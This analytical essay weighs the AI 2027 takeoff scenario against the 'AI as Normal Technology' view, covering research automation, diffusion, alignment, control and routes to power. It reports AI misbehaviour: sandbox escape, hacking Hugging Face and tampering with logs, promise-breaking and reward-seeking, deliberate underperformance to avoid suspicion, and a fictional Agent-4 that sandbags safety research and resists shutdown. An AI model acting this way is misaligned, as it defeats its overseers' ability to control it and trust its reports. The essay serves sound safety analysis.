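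Mathematics is an unusually good field for an unreliable system, because a proof checker such as Lean tests every inference mechanically. Failed attempts use up only computing time, and one success is enough. The length of the argument hardly matters, because the checker finds the wrong step and the system can try again. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but this takes far less work than checking 1,147 pages.

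The proofs show that AI's best performance is far higher than either camp expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, however, is about work without a proof checker, so the proofs do not settle which camp is right.

### Whether AI research is more like mathematics or office work

Some AI research is easy to check. Anyone can measure whether a training program runs faster and still gives correct results, and the Claude agents that beat two human researchers on a safety problem also had a score to aim for.

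AI agents have done much worse at research without such a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days to work. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' write-ups and firmly rejected both.

The agents' own reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also proposed directions that impressed the experts, then abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents stopped with more than half their budget unspent. The test covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are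 known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed.

Epoch AI tried to measure how well models do original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

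AI research therefore falls between the two. Experiments provide a check that most office work lacks, but they are slower, noisier and more expensive than a proof checker, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Failed attempts also use up computing power that other experiments need, so poor reliability tightens the compute limit as well as reducing the value of AI labour. If AI researchers set up half their experiments badly, a company in effect has half as many chips for research.

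Unreliable systems can still speed up research while people supervise them. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. METR found that Anthropic came to improve its models about twice as fast as before, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of approaching self-improvement. Unreliable systems could have produced that speedup with staff reviewing and redirecting their work.

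Supervision becomes harder as research accelerates. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's progress every week, far more than any human team could review. That speed requires either agents that are reliable without human checks or AI research that consists mostly of problems a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid gains on such problems, especially in efficiency, but doubt that these gains will add up to explosive progress. If Anthropic is right that AI advances mostly by trial and error, many of the necessary problems could be ones a computer can score.

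## Use inside AI companies and spread through the economy

A company that builds an AI model can put it to work as soon as training yields a usable version. It needs no customers and little outside permission. If AI research speeds up entirely inside such companies, hospitals and factories could take decades to adopt the same technology without slowing the takeoff. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow change concerns places like these, so AI 2027 could be right about the takeoff even if all of that evidence is correct.

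### Why diffusion takes decades

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each of the four stages between a new method and its effects on society has its own speed limit.

The first delay comes in turning a model into a working product. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis, which isn't available when a hospital needs a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as software that estimates criminal or insurance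 risk. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none uses a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testers do not foresee.

Users then have to learn what the product is good for. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then raised that share dramatically by choosing the model automatically, so a better product can sometimes make this learning unnecessary.

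Reorganisation is the slowest part of adopting a new technology. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once they had redesigned whole factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

Law also slows the adoption of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Regulators supervise medical devices, and doctors answer for their decisions under malpractice law and professional codes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to extend such rules to new uses of AI, as they did for automated trading after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.

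These delays also lengthen one another, because developers improve a product by watching people use it. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe enough to justify a larger one. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so this process may have to happen separately in every industry, and sometimes in every firm.

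### The most aggressive adopters

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, train its doctors and hire specialists to install the software, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just type in a treatment plan. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. He also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. Alexander considers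 this evidence that people are unlikely to wait decades to use AI for fear of small errors.

More importantly, Alexander claims that only three adopters matter much: AI companies, government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and have a strong incentive to use their latest models. For government, he cites a survey in which 51 per cent of employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, he cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in the AI 2027 scenario.

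There is much less evidence about AI use in government and the military than in AI companies. A contract shows only that an army intends to use AI, and an official who uses it every day may only be tidying up emails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that statistics on doctors also reveal too little about how they use AI. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. This gap suggests that measured use depends heavily on what a survey asks.

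### Whether a takeoff inside a company is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander's reply mostly talks past them. They think both benefits and risks depend on deployment, so a company could make rapid progress in its own data centre without changing the world much. Someone would first have to deploy the resulting systems in hospitals, banks or power stations, and every delay described above would apply to that decision.

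This argument answers the claim that AI will transform the economy quickly, but it works less well against a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. They therefore don't address the military, which is one of Alexander's three adopters.

The other problem is that internal use is already a form of deployment. Engineers give a new model access to the company's code, computers and sometimes passwords. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then, unasked, posted details of its method on several public websites. The model never reached the systems that held its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained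 model. But it reached the internet with no product launch, customer or regulator involved. A system that AI researchers trust with their own infrastructure could do harm before diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense has begun. Their case for slow diffusion does not help answer whether the company's safeguards would contain such a system, which is a question about control.

### How long a company has a model to itself

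Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave it only to selected partners for defending software against attack. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, fifteen weeks after its own staff had started using Mythos Preview.

Anthropic kept the model out of its coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks for signs that the model might damage the company's systems. Previously, the company had allowed internal use as soon as it judged a version ready.

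One model is not enough to show how long the interval usually is. Anthropic held this one back because of its unusual hacking ability, and a few outside testers had early versions before April. Anthropic also kept training the model during those weeks, so its partners received a better-behaved version than the one its staff first used.

The same interval matters more as research accelerates. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic in October, it makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. At the fiftyfold pace of Agent-4 in AI 2027, it would make almost six years of progress in that time. The public would then judge AI by systems far behind those the leading company uses.

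### How far AI has spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites Census Bureau figures that put the share of American businesses using AI at about a quarter. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms, and larger firms adopt AI more readily. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census research paper, puts the share at 18 per cent for late 2025 and early 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by workforce size. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so mainly to help people with their tasks, and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it.

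Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has reached many people but changed most firms only slightly, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Alexander replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that spending on AI is growing historically fast. His point about hours is reasonable, but about three-quarters of American businesses still do not use AI, according to the Census.

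### Developers in ordinary firms

Software companies should be among the fastest adopters of AI outside the AI industry. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that was unusually keen to use it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

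Output per developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44, reaching the target in the tenth month. It barely changed when the order went out, but rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use had not changed, and attribute a gain of roughly 1.5x to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or automated code review, so AI's full effect is somewhere between 1.5x and 2.1x. The added pull requests were larger than before and included more new features, which is evidence that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

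The gains were uneven. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may simply use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. An AI company probably has more heavy users and newer code than this firm, so it should gain more, and sooner.

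Writing more code does not by itself give people more software to use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

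| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages at which people still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. In the production function that economists use for computing power and labour, with equal weights, this elasticity means unlimited AI output at one stage could raise output at the next by only 26 per cent, unless people there also worked faster.

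Users are a further bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

When an AI company does research, its own researchers use the code they write, so neither the code nor the experiments need outside users. The equivalent of a software release is a better model, and getting from the code to that model is still limited by people, checks and the supply of chips.

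### The frictions that remain inside an AI company

Computing power is the hardest of these to remove. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain its staff reported from Mythos Preview would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. The company also looked into several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found them overstated. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

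AI companies also have to adapt to their own models. In a survey of 18 Anthropic employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around the model. If they are right, AI companies can adapt to a new model in months, whereas factories took decades to be redesigned for electricity.

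Security slows internal use because a company cannot safely give a model every permission that would make it more useful. Anthropic's monitoring found that in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, the model tried to get around restrictions that blocked its task. More rarely, it showed employees confidential material on web pages that outsiders could also open, and the company then added filters.

Safety checks took very little time, but the 24-hour review was too short to catch the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only during monitored use over the following weeks. Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model enough on long tasks, where the worst behaviour is rare and hard to provoke. A more thorough check would need more time or better preparation.

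Companies seem more willing to give up human review than any other source of friction. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so managers saw no obvious harm, though this measure misses many defects.

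AI developers show signs of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed over time. For the developers who rely most on AI agents, the share fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Since this group's share was already lower in early 2024, not all of the difference is due to agents. Companies may also treat their private code differently.

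Internal use therefore has frictions too, and they can be strong enough to turn a fourfold gain for researchers into less than a twofold gain in progress. An AI company can remove most of them itself, though the shortage of chips is largely outside its control. It can decide within a day to review less code, loosen a model's permissions or shorten a safety test, and a close rival gives it a reason to do all three. A hospital facing the delays in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, by contrast, cannot change medical law or its patients' habits.

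## Whether AI systems turn out aligned without special effort

An AI company that reviews less code and shortens its safety tests runs little risk if its systems reliably do what their developers intend. Such a company could be safe if any one of three claims is true, but people often treat the three as a single claim.

- Ordinary training gives AI systems good goals, because making a model useful also makes it do what people want.
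- Developers notice any remaining faults and fix them while they still can.
- Outside safeguards prevent a disaster even if a system has bad goals and nobody has noticed.

The race ending of AI 2027 can happen only if all three of these claims are false of superhuman systems. The claims are not independent, because a system that is good at appearing harmless can pass its safety tests and also get past the people who monitor it. If each claim had an even chance of being false, the chance that all three are false would therefore be higher than the one in eight expected if they were independent.

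| Claim | AI 2027 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives good goals | Denies it from Agent-3 onwards | Do not rely on it | Supposes it false for argument |
| Developers fix faults in time | False in the race ending, true in the slowdown ending | Expect tests to miss some faults | Supposes it false for argument |
| Safeguards are enough | Accepts it for weaker AI, denies it for superhuman AI | Rest their case on it | Relies on defences outside the company instead |

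The AI 2027 camp and Narayanan and Kapoor agree in their joint statement that nobody has solved alignment. Lifland and colleagues add that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations do not detect.

### The case for good goals by default

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more hopeful. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they argued that human writing is full of moral judgements, so a model learns human values well before it can do much harm. They added that developers can inspect and adjust every part of an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain.

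AI 2027 accepts part of the case that AI systems turn out aligned without special effort. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that a model just trained on internet text is harmless and understands ideas such as "virtuous" about as well as people do. Training it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant then works, at least at first, because developers only have to pick out a character the model can already imitate rather than write down human values from scratch.

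Commercial pressure also favors alignment, because customers do not want an agent that fakes its results. There are also signs of progress. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, although it sometimes gave auditors false measurements and broke explicit promises.

This argument has two weaknesses. Leading companies give their products a lot of safety training, so a product's good behavior does not show what ordinary training alone would produce. And a model that understands honesty may still act dishonestly if dishonesty earned higher scores in training.

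### How goals go wrong in AI 2027

The scenario's account of misalignment has four steps.

1. Training rewards what looks good. Most of it teaches the models to succeed at difficult tasks, and the small part meant to instil honesty works only where someone can check the answer. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people and repeats the company line.
2. Goals drift. Further training stretches the meaning of "honest" until a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie. It also turns means into ends. A model may at first gather information and resources in order to help people, but working through that reason every time takes computing power, so training gradually removes the reason and leaves the habit. Agent-3 is honest only about what its training could verify, but it does not plot. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down.
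3. The system hides its goals. Safety tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. It also does deliberately poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.
4. It shapes its successor. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single goal, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as one specific guess and say researchers disagree about what goals early AGI would have. They find it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. But they also think its scheming might well go unnoticed. In the story, researchers become suspicious partly because adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly.

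The account depends on the change from Agent-3 to Agent-4, because a company full of Agent-3s would have dishonest workers but not an organised opponent. Evidence that today's models cheat or flatter therefore supports the early part of the account much more than the later part.

### Learning to please the grader

During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training teaches models to pursue high scores instead of what developers want, a tendency called reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as an aligned one whenever the grader rewards what developers want.

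In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership want. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test. When they tried the prompt with GPT-5.5, the model recognised the test and wrote the code the way users wanted.

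Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on early and late versions of o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
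|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It already behaved as if dishonesty were rewarded, and it mostly stopped when it learned that the reward was for honesty. In a second test, which measured how often the model fabricated reports, beliefs about the grader again affected the late version far more than the early one.

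In one run, which Højmark and colleagues picked as a striking example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. This is a problem for the argument that models will behave well because they have learned human values, because the model could recognise the relevant value and still act against it.

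Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of programming tasks in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. During training, the model sided more and more with the grader, while its choices between the other authorities changed little. Better absorption of documents therefore could not fully explain the shift. But the trend was strong on only two of the four main sets of tasks, and mixed on the other two.

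Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and versions of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the model believed about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating versions' behaviour by 86. A model that learns to exploit one flawed test may therefore learn more generally that the grader's opinion is what counts. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, changes the training prompts to narrow the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards, but models can still learn the wrong lesson.

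Researchers deliberately trained those versions to cheat, so they do not show how often ordinary training has this effect. The two versions of o3 had no such training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, they reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs and acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in some runs they acted to please the grader without mentioning it, which a person reading their reasoning would have missed.

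These results support the first step in AI 2027's account and suggest why more training may not solve the problem. A model that gets a low score for lying might learn only that graders check for lies in that situation. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because tracking the grader scores well in many environments. This argument is mostly verbal so far. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

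A reward-seeking model is still very different from Agent-4. If it seeks only approval, it has little reason to overthrow the people who give it, though Højmark and colleagues warn that in an extreme case it might try to seize control of the reward process. Their method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and AI 2027 depends on the second kind. The tests of o3 also do not show how much of the tendency safety training would have removed.

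### Models that reason about their own training

To hide its goals from training, a model must be able to work out how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did this unprompted in routine tests, on tasks that did not mention training or future models. In some cases it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more common later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking.

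OpenAI reports similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes generated requests for the company to leave the model's answers out of training or give them a negative reward.

The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be the ones its developers wanted, which is some evidence for the hopeful view. A model that stays honest under a badly designed grader is safer than one that adopts whatever behavior scores well. But the same skill would let a model with bad goals keep them, and developers would find it hard to tell which kind of model they had.

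Some models already hide what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the answers to a test without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI found that by the end of o3's capabilities training, the model's reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was being tested.

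This weakens the claim that developers will notice faults in time, since a good test result may mean only that the model recognised the test. However, these models hid things within a single task, and none is known to have pursued a secret aim of its own across weeks of work, as Agent-4 does.

### The Hugging Face incident

Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI during a test in which about 1,200 AI agents were each meant to complete security exercises alone. The agents communicated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained private information there and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

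Chan and colleagues describe no aim that the agents had of their own beyond the exercises, so the agents resemble Agent-3 more than Agent-4. But the incident shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate and try to hide what they had done, apparently without any long-term plan to take power.

Tests of single agents may therefore understate what a large group will do. Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated something like this, noting that in two months Agent-4's copies would live through about a decade of shared history, long enough for new ideas to spread and change among them. But cooperating on an exercise is far easier than keeping up a conspiracy through months of ordinary work.

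### Using AI to repair AI

Developers are more likely to fix faults in time if AI can do much of the work. Claude agents beat two human researchers on a safety problem, which is some evidence that AI can do this and that alignment could keep pace with capability. But those agents had a score to improve, whereas in AI 2027 nobody can reliably measure the dangerous fault. Chan and colleagues add that the problem of using AI reliably to oversee other AI remains unsolved, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

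In the scenario, OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers and a huge number of Agent-3 copies that can run experiments quickly. But the researchers cannot trust Agent-3 to tell a real solution from one that only looks right.

Automated repair also assumes that the AI systems doing the repairs are aligned. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. There is much less evidence of this than of reward-seeking or cheating. Chan and colleagues use the incident at OpenAI as an illustration, but it involved agents escaping their limits, not corrupting a later model.

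### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI systems having good goals. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that control without alignment requires no scientific breakthroughs. They propose auditing systems before and during use, and monitoring them so that people can step in when something goes wrong.

They also warn against leaving safety decisions to the model. To judge whether a request is harmful, a model would need extensive information about the user, and giving it that access would break the security rule that each part of a system should have only the permissions it needs. They argue that it is better to defend the places where harm occurs. For example, filters and browser warnings work better against fraudulent emails than a model that refuses to write emails.

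The email example concerns people who misuse an obedient AI. It is less relevant to AI 2027, where the attacker is an AI that already works inside the company. Auditing and monitoring do apply in that case, but only if the auditors can understand what they see.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such safeguards are valuable while AI is close to human level, and a mediocre control system helps humanity survive in its slowdown ending. But the group expects control to fail later, and compares a superhuman AI to a hostile intelligence service. Ordinary computer security assumes that your own tools are not working against you, that attackers have limited resources and that the law will outlast them. Spy agencies cannot assume this, so they care most about whether their own people are loyal.

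The comparison also partly supports the other side. Spy agencies vet their staff, but because vetting sometimes fails, they also restrict what each person can see.

In their joint statement, both camps recommend the equivalent rule for AI, which is to treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also agree that current AI should not control data centres or technology companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain breaks the rule well before the takeover by putting Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The failure is therefore partly due to a human decision, and that part is not evidence that control is impossible.

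Obeying the rule would not remove the whole problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that OpenBrain uses 1 per cent of its computing power to run a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4. The monitor could then check a tenth of what Agent-4 computes. Using 10 per cent would let it check everything, but it would still be much less capable than Agent-4.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how capable AI can become. The guide to AI as Normal Technology takes as a basic premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Monitors may never fall hopelessly behind if that is right, but if it is wrong, the case for control does not cover the systems AI 2027 describes. Whether such a system could turn its escape into lasting power is a separate question.

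Both camps expect control to work on AI systems that are not superhuman in general. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident were at that level, yet they got past the limits that a leading company had set for them. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is not particularly hard. It does not show that better safeguards would also fail, since people discovered what had happened and can repair the weaknesses.

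## From capability to power in the world

An AI system that has escaped its developers' limits can copy files and send messages, but it does not yet command an army or own a factory. AI 2027 describes four ways its AIs gain that kind of power. They frighten leaders into building up their arms. Companies and governments give them authority because they decide faster and better than people. They direct factories that build robots in special economic zones, and they invent technology that nobody else has. These routes depend on one another, since a robot zone needs officials to approve it. The AIs kill people only at the end, when they already have a physical workforce of their own. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes this ending, in which drones hunt down the few survivors.

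### Intelligence, tools and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses the issue. They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Knowledge and tools, rather than biology, explain why people today can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors could not.

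Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to catastrophe into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power lets them escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so they want to block the first step by keeping power away from capable systems. People who fear superintelligence tend to think this is impossible, so they try to ensure that a very powerful AI would not act against human interests.

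Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they think few important tasks are like this. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated tools handle the steps that need a fast response, while people stay in charge of the whole plant.

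Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some tasks have an error floor. Suppose all the available information gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A more intelligent forecaster could not improve on that without more information. Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained people are already near the floor in forecasting and persuasion.

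Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project compares the argument about definitions to a joke paper which claims to prove that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. He agrees that an error floor exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought that nobody could forecast better than professional pundits. Since then, the political scientist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, and teams of them with better tools have done better still.

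*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduction to the risk, appeals to history in the same way. It cites Go, where AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.

In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Alexander has described their own view. Human performance rises as tools improve, and the lowest achievable error falls as data improve. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess or Go, does not benefit from huge amounts of calculation, so experts with fairly simple tools can forecast nearly as well as is possible.

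This is a reasonable claim about forecasting, but the argument from tools doesn't show who would hold power. If a general does as well as a military AI only by following its advice, the two are equally capable, but the AI makes the decisions. People keep control only if they can check the advice or get advice from a source that doesn't share the AI's goals.

### Authority that people hand over

An AI that gives good advice may not need to seize power. Alexander points to the American tariffs of April 2025, whose odd formula matched what four popular chatbots recommended when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI to set the tariffs. Even if an official asked a chatbot, the case would show only how easily advice can become policy, because the chatbot had no plan of its own.

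Narayanan and Kapoor concede that having a person approve every AI decision would not work in most settings. Doing so removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves decisions without really checking them or the organisation loses out to a less careful rival. They favour auditing, monitoring, systems that stop automatically when something crosses a safety threshold, and actions that people can reverse. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

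Market pressure of this kind restrains an AI that makes visible mistakes. It does much less to restrain Agent-5, which performs extremely well until it no longer needs permission. Good performance would earn such a system more authority. Automatic stops and reversible actions could still limit the damage, but somebody has to keep paying for them even after years without a failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour decentralisation partly because they worry about concentration of power. They say a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device could do enormous damage by accident.

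### Whether AI persuades better than people

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The condition about self-interest matters to them, and they criticise an earlier set of tests for not meeting it. Some participants in those tests only said whether they believed a claim. Others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither result shows whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

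The condition makes the prediction hard to refute. An AI could collect more for charity than a professional fundraiser, and the prediction would still stand, because the donors would have given up little and might be glad they gave. A proper test would require persuading people to do something that really hurts them, which few researchers could ethically attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, so it is unclear whether an AI that wins only because it never tires of arguing would count.

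Alexander replies that the best persuaders so far need not be the best possible. He suggests that someone who had only ever seen one village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections soon, but this had not happened by September 2025. That is some evidence against a sudden leap in persuasion, but only for the AI of that time.

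In AI 2027, the AIs must win over a small number of leaders rather than the general public. They argue openly for what they want but hide their motives. A president also hears from rivals, generals and journalists, who can contradict an AI adviser unless they rely on the same AI.

The prediction about persuading people to act against their interests could come true without preventing a takeover. The officers in AI 2027 believe that they are protecting their country, so nobody asks them to do anything they see as against their interests. If the prediction covers only people who know they will lose out, it does not apply to these officers. If it also covers people who are mistaken about their interests, it includes victims of fraud, and the right test would compare AI with a skilled con artist.

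### Whether AI forecasts better than people

The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The most prominent test, ForecastBench, uses questions about events that have not happened yet and covers much more than geopolitics. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

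In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The difference is small. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.081 on questions where the likelier outcome happens 91 per cent of the time, and about 0.101 where it happens 89 per cent of the time. Models' scores were improving by around 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

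AI models matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute says the results point more to parity than to an AI lead.

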